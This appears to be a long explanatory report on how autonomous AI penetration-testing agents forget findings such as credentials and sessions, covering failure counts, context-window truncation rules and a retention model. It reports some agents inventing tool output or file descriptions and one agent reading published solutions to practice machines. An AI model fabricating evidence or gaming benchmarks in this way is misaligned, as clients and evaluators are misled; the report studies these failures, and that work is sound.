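# Loss of engagement state in long autonomous penetration tests

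## What a penetration test accumulates and where an agent keeps it

A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack on a computer system. Testers use the methods of real attackers to look for weaknesses so that the owner can repair them. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would, according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The work is slow and needs experts. Since about 2023, researchers have built AI agents to do parts of it. In these agents, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) chooses the commands and ordinary software runs them.

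These agents handle single tools fairly well but are worse at remembering what they have found. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested three chat models on a set of practice machines and identified lost session context as the most frequent reason for failure. An agent with context loss behaves as though it did not know a result it had already obtained. It repeats a scan, asks for a password that it read an hour ago, or contradicts its own earlier finding.

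### The course of a test

A penetration test begins with what NIST calls the planning phase. Before any testing, the testers and the client set goals, obtain management's approval and write rules of engagement, which fix what the testers may touch and by what means. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, an industry guide, describes defining the scope as arguably one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test.

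The next phase is reconnaissance, in which the testers find out which machines, or hosts, exist. During enumeration they identify the services on each host (such as a web server, a database or a remote login), along with their port numbers and software versions, since a version number often points to a known weakness. During exploitation they use such a weakness to gain access. From a captured host they then look for higher privileges, stored passwords, and other machines that they could not reach from outside. In the reporting phase they give the client a list of weaknesses, their severity and the repairs.

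In practice, testers don't move through the phases strictly in order. NIST's diagram of the process has an arrow from attack back to discovery, because testers see a new part of the network from each host they capture. Reporting runs alongside the other phases, and testers keep written logs from the start. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) describes the usual search pattern as broad at first, across everything exposed, and then deep along the most promising paths. Testers keep deciding which path to drop and which to resume, and they base each decision on results from earlier phases.

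### Engagement state

Engagement state is everything that the testers have established so far. It contains:

- hosts, with their network addresses, names and operating systems;
- services, with ports, versions, settings and any known weaknesses;
- credentials, meaning user names, passwords, password hashes (scrambled forms from which a tester can sometimes recover the password) and login tickets;
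- open sessions, such as a command line on a captured host or a tunnel through it;
- failed attempts, with what the testers tried and where;
- the limits of the permitted scope.

The first four follow the database that Deng and colleagues built for their 2026 agent, PentestGPT v2, which also gives vulnerabilities their own entry type. Failed attempts are equally worth recording. *APT-Agent* (2026), which presents another such agent, attributes repeated commands and inefficient exploration to forgotten failures and successes. An attempt that failed under some conditions may also work under others. PentestGPT v2 returns to abandoned paths when it finds a new credential that might supply what was missing, so "these three passwords failed on this login" is far more useful than "login failed".

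Scope differs from the rest because a lapse can harm someone outside the test. NIST advises testers to confirm, before they begin, that every public address on their list belongs to the client. Clients may also forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Security* that an instruction in the model's prompt cannot enforce such limits, because a prompt does not filter what executes. They place the check in ordinary software between the model and the network, where it works whether or not the rule is still in the model's context.

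An agent should keep even minor findings for hours, because their importance often depends on something nobody has found yet. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a simulated company network where a captured login yields an ordinary user's password, which gives access to a badly configured certificate service, which leads to control of the whole network. Taken alone, the exposed login and the weak password each rate as medium severity. The paper's method raises three medium findings to critical once it traces the path they open. The ratings come from the paper's own scoring rule and a single run on synthetic data, so they illustrate the point but don't show how common it is.

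Early in a test, an agent might find a user name and password in a settings file on host A. They give it no new access there. About two hundred steps later, the agent reaches host B, where an administrator has reused the same credentials. If the agent still has them, it can log in with one command. Practice machines contain the same pattern on a smaller scale. On Falafel, a hard machine from the training platform Hack The Box, database credentials in a configuration file open a user's account, which leads to a second user and finally to full control.

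### The agent's loop

A language model retains nothing between calls, so apart from what it learned in training, it has only the text it receives in the current call. The software around it, called the harness, supplies that text. The model proposes a command, usually with some reasoning, and the harness runs the command on a testing machine. The harness then adds the reasoning, command and output to the transcript, a running record of the test, and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which proposes the next command.

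Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, write the same loop in symbols. At step *i* the model produces a thought *T*ᵢ and an action *A*ᵢ, the harness carries out the action and obtains an observation *O*ᵢ, and the history *H* grows by all three:

*H* ← *H* ∪ (*T*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, *O*ᵢ)

They note that many agents feed all of *H* back as a new, longer prompt. At each step, their own agent instead has the model condense *H* into a summary of the main findings, then chooses the action from only that summary and the latest step. Because the full history stays in storage, a password missing from one summary can reappear in the next.

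The loop has changed little since the first experiments, except that software now runs the model's commands in place of a person. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, certified testers entered exactly what the model suggested, errors included, and reported the results back without comment. Simple single-agent designs remain competitive. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source testing agents on the same web challenges with the same model, and three single-agent designs ranked among the top six on easy and medium tasks. They say this depends on managing the context adequately, and they count memory management among the key influences on performance.

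Harnesses differ in how long they keep a transcript. The attacker in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), an experiment with decoy systems, keeps its history and tool outputs for a single attempt on one host. With that limit, the password from host A is available during the attempt on host B only if the harness passes it on.

dos Santos describes agents of this kind in general as holding the engagement in one flat transcript. This is too sweeping. PentestGPT, one of his examples, maintains a task tree, which *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes as an external record of what the agent has tried, what it has discovered and what it should explore next. An external record is any store of findings outside the transcript, and the model still sees only those parts of it that the harness or the model's own queries bring into the next call.

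### Tokens and the context window

Models process text as tokens, pieces of a few characters each. A common English word is one or two tokens, while a network address or a password hash breaks into many. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, and the standing instructions, tool descriptions and transcript must all fit within it. In 2023 Deng and colleagues worked with limits of 8,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 32,000 for GPT-4; their 2026 paper refers to models that accept a million.

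Security tools quickly fill the agent's context window because they report everything they checked. A network scan lists every host and its open ports. A tool that guesses page addresses on a web server can return a line for each guess, and fetching a web page returns all its code. Perhaps one line in a thousand matters, and the tool can't identify which one.

Noumi and colleagues estimate how quickly tool traffic fills the context window. They assume a window of 200,000 tokens, with 12,000 taken up by instructions and tool descriptions, and about 28,000 tokens of tool traffic from each phase of work. The remaining 188,000 tokens then hold fewer than seven phases. They did not measure these figures, though they consider 28,000 modest for a phase that includes a web crawl and a scanner's raw output. They add that the model cannot detect the loss, because from inside the window, text that the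 harness has removed looks the same as text that never existed.

Cost is another reason to set a harness's transcript limit well below the size of the context window, even though providers can reuse some of the work between calls. If every step added 1,000 tokens, a test of 234 steps would end with a transcript of 234,000 tokens, but the model would have read about 27 million in total, because each call rereads the whole transcript.

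Many harnesses therefore shorten a tool's output before it enters the transcript. PentestGPT has a separate module for this, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes another agent, EnIGMA, whose summarisers condense responses that would otherwise exceed the window. This saves a lot of context, but the summary may drop the password in the settings file, which is a single line in a long listing and looks unimportant when the agent finds it.

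### Four ways to lose the password

Between host A and host B the agent can lose the password in four ways.

- Eviction: the transcript outgrows the window, or a limit that the harness sets, and the harness removes the oldest text, including the contents of the settings file.
- Neglect within the window: the password still stands in the text that the model receives, far back among scan results, and the model proposes its next command as though it were absent.
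- Omission from a summary: the harness replaces the transcript with a summary so that work can go on (compaction), or passes a summary to a fresh agent (handoff), and the summary mentions the search of host A without the password.
- Retrieval failure: the password sits in an external record, but neither the harness nor the model brings it up when the agent reaches host B.

The commands look the same whatever the cause. The agent reaches host B and starts guessing passwords, or goes back to search host A again. Telling the causes apart requires inspecting the exact text the model received at that step. The remedies also differ. A larger context window postpones eviction but does not restore a password that a summary has already dropped.

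### The test sets

Researchers measure these agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Most use the capture-the-flag format, in which an agent proves success by reading a secret string called the flag. Hack The Box offers such machines online, and VulnHub offers them as downloadable virtual machines. The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues drew 13 machines from the two platforms and broke them into 182 sub-tasks. AutoPenBench combines teaching exercises with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024. The XBOW web tasks are named after an offensive-security platform. GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, imitates a company's Windows network. The web-security organisation OWASP lists it in its *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* with five machines in three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines under common administration.

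| Test set | What the agent faces | Length of a task |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW web tasks | 104 web security challenges | 1–3 exploitation steps; median 12 model calls |
| Hack The Box and VulnHub machines | 13 single machines, from first scan to full control | 9–22 sub-tasks; median 87 model calls |
| AutoPenBench | 33 vulnerable systems: 22 teaching exercises, 11 with published vulnerabilities | 3–19 commands in the reference solution |
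| GOAD | A five-host practice Windows network | 5–10 chained steps; median 234 model calls |

The call counts come from Deng and colleagues (2026) and apply to PentestGPT v2 running on GPT-5.2; other agents need more or fewer calls. Only GOAD includes the full password problem, where a credential from one host opens another. Solutions to the older Hack The Box and VulnHub machines are public, so a model that saw one in training may reach the right step without using its own earlier findings, which would hide a loss of state.

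All four sets are also short compared with commercial work. PentestGPT v2 took a median of 186 minutes for a GOAD run. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that about 71% of human penetration tests are done within a single week.

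## Recorded cases of forgetting and how often they are counted

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing system made of several cooperating agents and uses a short dialogue to explain why such a system needs a longer memory. In the dialogue, the model states that the target runs Linux and gives its network address. Later, in the exploitation stage, the user asks how to run an exploit. The model answers that it needs the operating system and address, which it gave earlier, and starts explaining how to find them. In a companion dialogue, the model calls for a scan of every port on the target, receives the results, and begins the next stage by calling for the same scan in the same words.

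Shen and colleagues present these dialogues as examples of what a model may do when its context window is short, without naming a model or a run. They also describe a version that wastes more work, in which an agent loses its progress partway through an exploit and starts again from the beginning. The examples show clearly what to look for in a transcript, but they provide no evidence of how often forgetting happens.

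In their 2026 paper on PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues describe the loss that matters most in a network test. An agent finds credentials during reconnaissance but no longer has them when exploitation begins, so it either searches for them again or fails to log in. They define this as a pattern seen across many failed runs, but don't show a complete run where it happens.

Deng and colleagues come closest to reporting a single case of forgetting in their account of the older PentestGPT's attempt on Falafel. The agent extracted password hashes from the site's database and failed 47 times to crack them with various word lists and rules. The format of the administrator's hash suggested a way to bypass the login without cracking, and they write that degraded context kept the model from going back to look at it. They don't show whether the hash was still in the model's context by then, so the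 agent could equally have been fixated on cracking.

### Cases from logged runs

Noumi and colleagues found their case in a run of Inspectra, a testing platform they built and operate. Inspectra read through a code repository, ran its analysis, tested the live application, and then began writing its report. Nothing crashed and no error appeared, but by the final section the report's findings contradicted evidence the system had recorded three phases earlier. The report also confidently described files the system had never opened.

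When they added instrumentation, they found that a single session had run through the whole scan, and that the early evidence was no longer in the model's context when it wrote the report. This is eviction, and the incident led to their model of how fast a context window fills. It is only one run, on their own platform, but the diagnosis rests on a check of what the model could see, which is missing from both the PentestAgent dialogues and the Falafel account. The case is also more worrying than a repeated scan, because a client who receives a contradictory report may believe it. A repeated scan wastes time but leaves an obvious trace in the log.

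*Big Enough to Break Out*, by Lovelace and colleagues, describes a trial in which an agent repeated its own work. They ran the original PentestGPT design with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, against a public practice machine called Tr0ll, with a person typing in the commands. For roughly the first two thirds of the trial, the agent kept enumerating the machine's remote-login service and analysing the same file of captured network traffic as though it had not already done so. The reviewers counted at least three instances. The harness trimmed the conversation to about forty messages, so the loss of earlier messages is a plausible cause, but the reviewers did not match the repeats to the messages that had been dropped.

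Agents also lose track of where they are. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), which introduces the testing agent Intentest, reports failures on long tasks in which an agent mistook its own attacking machine for the target and searched it for the flag. In other runs the agent already had a command line on the target but judged that the exploit had failed and took a detour that roughly doubled the number of rounds. The paper attributes these failures to rigid procedures and unreliable memory of state, which led agents to verify the same things repeatedly, and it rules out an exhausted budget as the cause. In these runs, agents lost the engagement state's entry for open sessions, whereas in the PentestAgent dialogues they lost entries about hosts.

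### The 2023 count

Deng and colleagues first counted such failures in a 2023 study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, in which testers typed in the commands that the models proposed. A run ended when the model finished the machine or reached a deadlock. GPT-4 took full control of five machines, Bard of two and GPT-3.5 of one. Three certified testers also solved the machines independently to check how the researchers had split them into sub-tasks.

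The researchers then sorted the reasons for failure in 195 trials:

| Cause | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| No valid exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

Lost session context, their name for context loss, heads the list for each of the three models.

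The totals add up to 285, 90 more than the number of trials, so many trials must have received more than one cause. The 74 cases represent 38% of the 195 trials, assuming the coders marked each cause at most once per trial. If they counted repeated occurrences within a trial, the 74 cases would come from fewer trials and the share would be lower.

It is also a little unclear whether the 195 trials include successful ones. Deng and colleagues describe the table as covering failed trials, but call the 195 simply "the 195 trials". Three models on 13 machines make 39 pairings, and 195 is exactly five times 39, which suggests five attempts per pairing and 65 per model. On that assumption, the rates would be 38% for GPT-3.5, 28% for GPT-4 and 48% for Bard. The 195 would then include successful trials, and the overall share among failed trials would be higher than 38%.

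Given their account of how the runs went wrong, some overlap between the causes is to be expected. They found that the models strongly preferred the most recent task and pursued it depth-first, rarely switching targets before exhausting the current one. Combined with lost context, this led the models to fixate on a single service, neglect their earlier discoveries and get stuck. A coder could fairly mark such a trial as both lost context and deadlock.

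The paper attributes the lost context to eviction, but it gives GPT-4's limit as 32,000 tokens when describing the set-up and as 8,000 when explaining the failures. The difference matters to this explanation because a conversation of 20,000 tokens would have lost more than half its text under the smaller limit and nothing under the larger one.

Neither figure would show what the model received, because the researchers used the public ChatGPT and Bard services, where the provider's software decides how much of a long conversation to pass to the model. The 74 cases therefore probably include some where earlier text had been dropped and others where the model received the text but did not use it. The table makes the size of the problem in 2023 reasonably clear, but it does not show the mechanism.

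### The 2026 coding of 200 failed runs

Three years later, Deng and colleagues returned to the question, this time studying software agents instead of human typists. They took 200 traces of failed attempts, 40 from each of five open-source systems: the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. Two researchers read the traces independently and used open coding, building the categories from what they found instead of starting with a fixed list. They settled disagreements by discussion.

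The failures fall into two groups. In Type A failures, or capability gaps, the agent describes the right approach but fails to carry it out, for instance because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. In Type B failures, or complexity barriers, the agent has already used the necessary tools and knowledge successfully in the session but still fails to find its way through the task.

| Category | Share of 200 failed runs |
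|---|---|
| **Type A: capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misparsed output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Type B: complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Context forgetting | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Failure to link the stages of an attack | 12% |

Context forgetting accounts for about 36 runs, making it the largest category in Type B and the second largest overall. The six categories sum to exactly 100%, so each run evidently has only one recorded cause.

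The 18% figure may understate how many runs lost state. Deng and colleagues describe the last category in the table as agents that complete individual stages but cannot connect them, "losing state between phases". Some of those runs would count as context loss under this report's definition, and if all of them did, the share would rise to 30%. The poor-balance category is less of a concern because it covers agents that keep collecting information without acting on it.

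The type of failure differed sharply with the length of the task. On the short XBOW web tasks, 68% of failures were Type A, while on the GOAD network, 79% were Type B. The second figure covers all four Type B categories, so it is not a rate of forgetting on realistic networks, and the paper gives no separate figure for forgetting on GOAD. If forgetting made up the same share of Type B failures there as it does overall, it would account for roughly a quarter of GOAD failures. That is a guess, and the true figure could well be higher, since longer chains give an agent more to forget.

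The overall figures depend on how many runs came from each test set, which the researchers describe only briefly as sampling "proportionally across benchmarks". If that means in proportion to the number of targets, about 85% of the runs would be web tasks. The Type B share could then be at most 42%, even if every remaining run were Type B, but the reported share is 58%. Taking a third of the runs from each test set would fit that figure if the Type B share on the single practice machines were about 63%. The 18% is therefore probably an average over a deliberately balanced mixture, and is not a reliable guide for testers who mainly work on company networks.

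The paper doesn't report how often the two coders agreed before they talked, which would show how clear the categories are. It also doesn't report which models produced the 200 traces, although the researchers ran the five systems with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The published table therefore doesn't show whether forgetting was concentrated in the oldest of these models or spread evenly. Even if the 200 runs are treated as a random sample, the 18% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

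They tested part of the scheme experimentally. Adding tool documentation and usage instructions to PentestGPT raised its completion of the web tasks from 27% to 38%, as one would expect if Type A failures come from missing capabilities. This supports the distinction between Type A and Type B, but it doesn't test the distinctions within Type B, where a coder has to decide whether an agent forgot a path or chose badly among the paths it remembered.

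Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, which presents a competing agent, argue that PentestGPT v2's published scores are inflated because the agent searched the internet and found other people's solutions to the practice machines. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the success rates, and an agent that reads a solution online has little need for its own notes. But the criticism does not directly affect the 18% figure, which comes from 200 coded failures of five earlier systems.

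### Why the two counts do not show a trend

The figures of 38% for 2023 and 18% for 2026 don't show that lost context became half as common. The most basic reason is that a trial could have several causes in 2023 but only one in 2026. The other five causes in the 2023 table add up to 211, more than the number of trials, so every trial with lost context could in principle also have had another cause. If the coders had picked one main cause per trial, the share for lost context could have been anywhere from 0 to 38%.

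In the Tr0ll trial, the agent repeated its earlier analysis for most of the run. It then found an address hidden in a program file, mistook this web server path for a memory location, and spent the remaining time tracing it in a debugger. Lovelace and colleagues, in *Big Enough to Break Out*, judged that the trial finally failed because the agent misread this output and missed the way forward, and stated that context loss was not the terminal failure. Under the 2023 rule, the trial would add one case to lost context and at least one to misreading. Under a single-cause rule, it might add nothing to lost context, even though the agent forgot its own work at least three times.

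The systems also differed. The 2023 table describes bare chat models, while the 2026 runs came from agents with a good deal of software around them, some of it designed to preserve state, such as PentestGPT's task tree. The test sets changed too, from single practice machines in 2023 to a mixture of short web tasks, single machines and a network in 2026. Either change alone could raise or lower the count.

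Even with identical rules and tasks, the share of failures caused by forgetting is hard to compare over time because it changes when other causes become more or less common. If better tools had prevented all 52 of the 2026 failures due to missing tools or incorrect syntax, the 36 cases of forgetting would make up 24% of the remaining 148 failures, even though agents forgot no more often than before. Stronger agents also get further into a test, so they collect more findings and have more chances to forget one.

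Deng and Liu lead both papers, and each paper follows its failure analysis with a new system that addresses the failures found. This is normal in engineering research and no reason to distrust the numbers, but it means the field's two main counts are not independent of each other. Li and colleagues complain that the literature severely lacks detailed failure analysis, which is a fair complaint on this topic.

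A small independent check gave a different result. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three stalled trials of the older PentestGPT design, one on a machine called Bob and two on Tr0ll. They found context loss in one trial and fixation in all three. Three trials can't overturn a table of 195 or 200, but they suggest that the answer depends heavily on who reads the transcripts and what definitions they use. That adds to the dispute over whether memory or planning is the real limit.

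### Telling forgetting from fixation and invention

*Big Enough to Break Out* gives the most explicit definitions of those discussed here. Besides context loss, in the sense used so far, they include fixation, in which the agent keeps varying an unsuccessful tactic without changing its broader approach. A hallucinated finding is an unsupported fact that the agent asserts and then reasons from. In false output interpretation, the agent draws a conclusion that a tool's output does not support. In failure to identify the solution path, the relevant findings are present but the agent doesn't connect them into a next step.

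A coder who sees a suspicious command therefore has to check the earlier transcript. If an earlier output contains the relevant fact and the agent now acts as if it had never seen it, the coder labels it context loss. If the agent evidently remembers that its attempts failed but tries another small variation anyway, the coder labels it fixation. If no output contained the fact the agent relies on, the agent invented it.

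Fixation is the hardest to separate from forgetting, because both produce repetition. Under the strict test for progress that Lovelace and colleagues use, changing only a user name, a path, a word list or a command option does not count as a different approach. In their other Tr0ll trial, the agent found a directory containing a file whose name was itself the password. It mistook the decoy text inside the file for the password and spent about ten cycles guessing logins. This was not forgetting, because the agent had never recognised the file name as the password. The 47 failed cracking attempts on Falafel also look more like fixation than lost context, although Deng and colleagues mention degraded context in explaining them.

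Password guessing is an especially poor sign of forgetting, because models do it by habit. In the 2023 study, brute-force guessing was the most common unnecessary operation, with 235 instances across the three models, against 81 for the next most common. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models picked it up from reports of real break-ins, which often mention it. So when an agent starts guessing on host B, someone coding the transcript can't conclude that it has lost the password from host A without finding that password earlier in the transcript. Li and colleagues also saw agents waste effort on repeated failed logins. They attribute this to a "depth-first trap", in which the growing record of failures on one branch draws the model further into that branch. On that account, the agent has too much of its recent history in view, so it is odd to call this forgetting.

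*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports the opposite kind of error, in which the agent relies on a success that never happened. In several runs, notably with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent went on to later steps as though it held valid administrator credentials, although every search for credentials had failed. One could also say that the agent behaved as though it did not know the searches had failed, which almost exactly matches the definition of context loss. The paper attributes the error to agents giving too much weight to weak signals such as partial outputs, which would make it a misreading. It adds that the judge, itself a model, could mistake partial evidence for a completed task, so an automatic count of these errors would be affected by the judge's mistakes.

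In the Inspectra case, the model lost context and contradicted earlier evidence, and it also invented descriptions of files it had not opened. If Noumi and colleagues are right about the cause, it invented these descriptions in place of the missing evidence. Someone classifying the failure from the final report alone would probably have recorded a hallucination, because the context loss was visible only in the session.

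Misread output causes a similar problem. One agent in *Staying on the Attack Path* had a working command line but judged it a failure. It never registered the session, so it had nothing to forget. Under Lovelace and colleagues' definitions, this would be false output interpretation, but *Staying on the Attack Path* groups the run with others whose common cause includes unreliable state memory. Both descriptions are defensible, so adding up counts from the two papers would combine different things.

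Researchers can classify errors more directly when they write the transcript themselves, because they know what it contains. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues gave models 50 short tasks with known correct answers and padded the context with realistic tool output from other runs. Once the context was more than 40% full, the models ignored relevant information from earlier in the context in 42% of failures, invented tool output in 31%, and ran a plausible but wrong command in 27%. All three could look like forgetting in an ordinary transcript, although in the first group the information was still in the context. The tasks were single instructions, so these proportions may not hold for an agent several hours into a test.

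Software can also count repeats. Lovelace and colleagues wrote a script that does this in two ways. The strict count includes only tasks that the agent repeats with the same objective, while the loose count includes every return to a service or page that the agent has already examined. In three long runs of a newer version of PentestGPT against a Hack The Box machine called Enigma, the strict count was zero and the loose count was between 20 and 25 per run. They checked the individual returns and found that each followed newly recorded evidence and that no two had the same objective.

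Good testers also make such returns. Going back to a login page with a new password is correct, but a careless count would include it as a lapse. The strict measure would miss an agent that forgets a scan and then orders it again under a slightly different description, so the reviewers read the cases in between by hand.

Sometimes the evidence of forgetting is a step the agent never takes, which is even harder to count. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) comes close to measuring the password problem directly, with 400 runs by four models against the same vulnerable machine. The small open model Qwen2.5-Coder 14B found credentials through the machine's file-transfer service and tried them on its remote login in 57% of runs, although nothing in the model's instructions suggested this. Of the other three models, only GPT-4o-mini ever reused credentials.

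The results do not establish that the remaining two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite, forgot the password or did not think of using it, because the models ran under different conditions. The harness kept the full conversation for Qwen and trimmed the history unequally across the models, and GPT-4o-mini had more steps. Provider overload also cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate the effect of the model from that of context management, and it proposes a further batch with the same history retention for every model.

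## How findings drop out of a full context window

Ordinary software does the eviction before the model receives any text. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the instructions and tool descriptions take up 12,000 of the context window's 200,000 tokens, there is room for 188 steps, ignoring the small space needed for the model's reply. In the earlier example of the password from host A, the agent reads the settings file at step 20 and reaches host B at step 220.

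1. Before each call, the harness counts the tokens it is about to send. For the first 188 steps everything fits.
2. After that, the harness has to remove an old step for every new one. If it starts with the oldest, the settings file is gone when the model chooses step 209.
3. At step 220 the model receives the instructions, followed by steps 32 to 219. The password isn't there, and nothing marks the place where the first 31 steps used to be.
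4. The model proposes the command it would have proposed if the agent had never searched host A, and the agent starts guessing passwords.

No error appears at any point, and the password may still be in the harness's log on disk.

A finding stays in the context window until its latest mention is evicted. If the model repeats the password in its reasoning at step 150, that copy stays in view until step 338. An open session that the agent uses constantly is therefore fairly safe. The findings most at risk are those the agent hasn't needed yet, such as an untried credential or a login that failed early on.

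### Who removes the text

By default, the main providers' programming interfaces (APIs), through which a harness reaches the model, now reject a transcript that is too long instead of trimming it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, an input larger than the window produces an error on every Claude model. OpenAI also returns an error unless the developer has chosen an automatic setting, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. CloudBase's *Context Management* describes the same two settings for Tencent's cloud service, again with refusal as the default. Google appears to refuse as well. In *Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Fredrik1 reported an error when a batch of PDF files exceeded the limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

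Providers used to drop text silently more often. Anthropic's older guide *Understanding the context window* describes the error as replacing silent truncation starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some products still truncate. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text as new text comes in, and OpenAI's Realtime API drops messages from the beginning unless the developer turns this off, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*. The public chat services in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues may have done the same.

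Automatic truncation can also cut text earlier than a developer expects. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users sent GPT-5.2 a single message of about 137,000 tokens, well within its context window. With automatic truncation on, the API counted only about 72,000 tokens and gave no error. When they split the same text into two messages of about 68,000 each, all of it went through. They inferred a cap of roughly 70,000 tokens on any single item, though this is their own explanation. They tested synthetic text in user messages, but a harness that passes on a huge scan as one item might lose half of it in the same way.

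For most agents that work through an API, the harness's developer chooses what to delete. The developer can therefore try to fix the problem by inspecting the deletion rule and changing it.

### What each cutting rule loses first

The simplest rule deletes the oldest messages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, includes a rule of this kind in its general harness, Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect by default starts trimming when the input reaches 90% of the window, and it keeps the latest 80% of the messages along with the system instructions and the original task. In the example above, the first trim would come at about step 170 and remove roughly the first 33 steps, including the settings file. The agent would lose the password about twenty steps before the window was full, and about forty steps earlier than under plain deletion.

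A rule that deletes the oldest text first affects reconnaissance findings most, because reconnaissance comes first. The agent loses its map of hosts and services while it keeps the details of its latest exploit attempt. The rule also eventually deletes any scope limits that the client adds in an ordinary message during the test. Microsoft's agent framework, for example, always preserves system messages but protects other messages only if they are recent, according to Microsoft's *Compaction*.

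A sliding window keeps a fixed number of recent exchanges, even when the context window has room for more. One version of Microsoft's rule counts turns, each of which starts with a user message and includes every command up to the next user message. If an autonomous agent receives only one user message, at the start, the whole test is one turn and the rule never removes anything. The other version counts each command and its result as one group. Microsoft's example keeps the last 20 groups, so the password would be gone by step 41. The limit of about forty messages in the Tr0ll trial left the agent with a similarly short history.

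Other rules remove tool outputs, which take up most of the space. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional rule that clears the oldest tool results once the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent. The model's reasoning and commands stay. Anthropic argues that the model no longer needs an old result once it has processed it. That is often true in programming, but not for a password on one line of a settings file. The password disappears at about step 90 unless the model wrote it into its reasoning. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, which would help if the agent read credentials through a separate tool.

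A harness can also shorten a long output as it arrives. Docker offers a limit that keeps the beginning and end of an oversized result and replaces the middle with a marker. This works well for a program log, where the error is usually at the end. In a scan that lists hosts in address order, an important finding can appear anywhere, and the cut would remove the hosts in the middle of the range. The model would never receive the findings about those hosts. A researcher who found a password for one of them in the harness's full log might wrongly record that the model had forgotten it.

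The table applies these rules to the same example. The last column assumes 1,000 tokens per step, most of it tool output.

| Rule | What the agent loses first | Sign left for the model | When the password goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest text when the window is full | Early hosts, services and credentials | None | Step 209 |
| Trim to 80% of messages (Inspect's default) | The same, but earlier and in blocks | None | About step 170 |
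| Clear old tool results (Anthropic's default values) | Details that the model never repeated | A placeholder beside each command | About step 90 |
| Keep the last 20 exchanges | Anything the agent has not used recently | None | Step 41 |
| Shorten long outputs | The middle of long listings | A marker at the cut | Possibly step 20, on arrival |
| Refuse the call | Nothing, but the run stops | None; the harness receives the error | Never |

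Refusing an overlong request preserves every finding, but the harness still has to shorten the transcript for the test to continue. Developers often combine rules for doing this. One of Microsoft's examples first collapses old tool results, then summarises older exchanges, then keeps the last four user turns, and deletes the oldest text only if the transcript is still too long. Microsoft marks the framework as experimental.

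The rules also differ in whether a cut is permanent. Inspect keeps the full history and shortens only what the model sees, and Anthropic's clearing rule leaves the developer's own copy of the conversation intact. Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, writes the edits into the run's message history, and they carry over to later steps, as Pydantic's *Compaction* explains. A harness that still has the full history can put the password back when the agent reaches host B, but one using Pydantic's approach can do so only if it has saved the text somewhere else.

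### The saturation model

Noumi and colleagues wrote a formula for eviction after they had traced a self-contradictory Inspectra report to it. They treat a test as a single long session with numbered phases, in which phase *i* adds δᵢ tokens of tool traffic, reasoning and retrieved text. The window holds *W* tokens and the fixed prompt takes *w*₀ of them, which leaves an effective capacity of

*W*ₑ = *W* − *w*₀

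If the harness keeps the most recent text, the record of phase *i* is still visible in phase *n* when everything from phase *i* onwards fits:

δᵢ + δᵢ₊₁ + … + δₙ ≤ *W*ₑ

Retention fidelity, written Φₙ, is the number of phases that meet this condition divided by *n*. If every phase adds the same number of tokens, δ, the formula reduces to

Φₙ = min(1, ⌊*W*ₑ / δ⌋ / *n*)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

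If the effective capacity is 188,000 tokens and each phase uses 28,000, as in their earlier estimate, six whole phases fit, and the agent loses part of the first phase during the seventh. A one-million-token window has an effective capacity of 988,000 tokens, enough for 35 whole phases.

| Phases so far | Still visible, 200,000-token window | Still visible, 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
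| 7 | 86% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 50 | 12% | 70% |
| 100 | 6% | 35% |

These percentages include the phase in progress, which is always visible here. Excluding it, an agent in its tenth phase can see five of the nine earlier phases (56%), and an agent in its twentieth can see five of nineteen (26%).

Inspectra's configuration gives an idea of how many phases a test might have. It uses one agent for initial intelligence, six for reconnaissance, five for exploitation, one for attacks on AI features and one for the report. If a single session did all of that work in 14 phases of 28,000 tokens each, 43% of the phases would be visible at the end.

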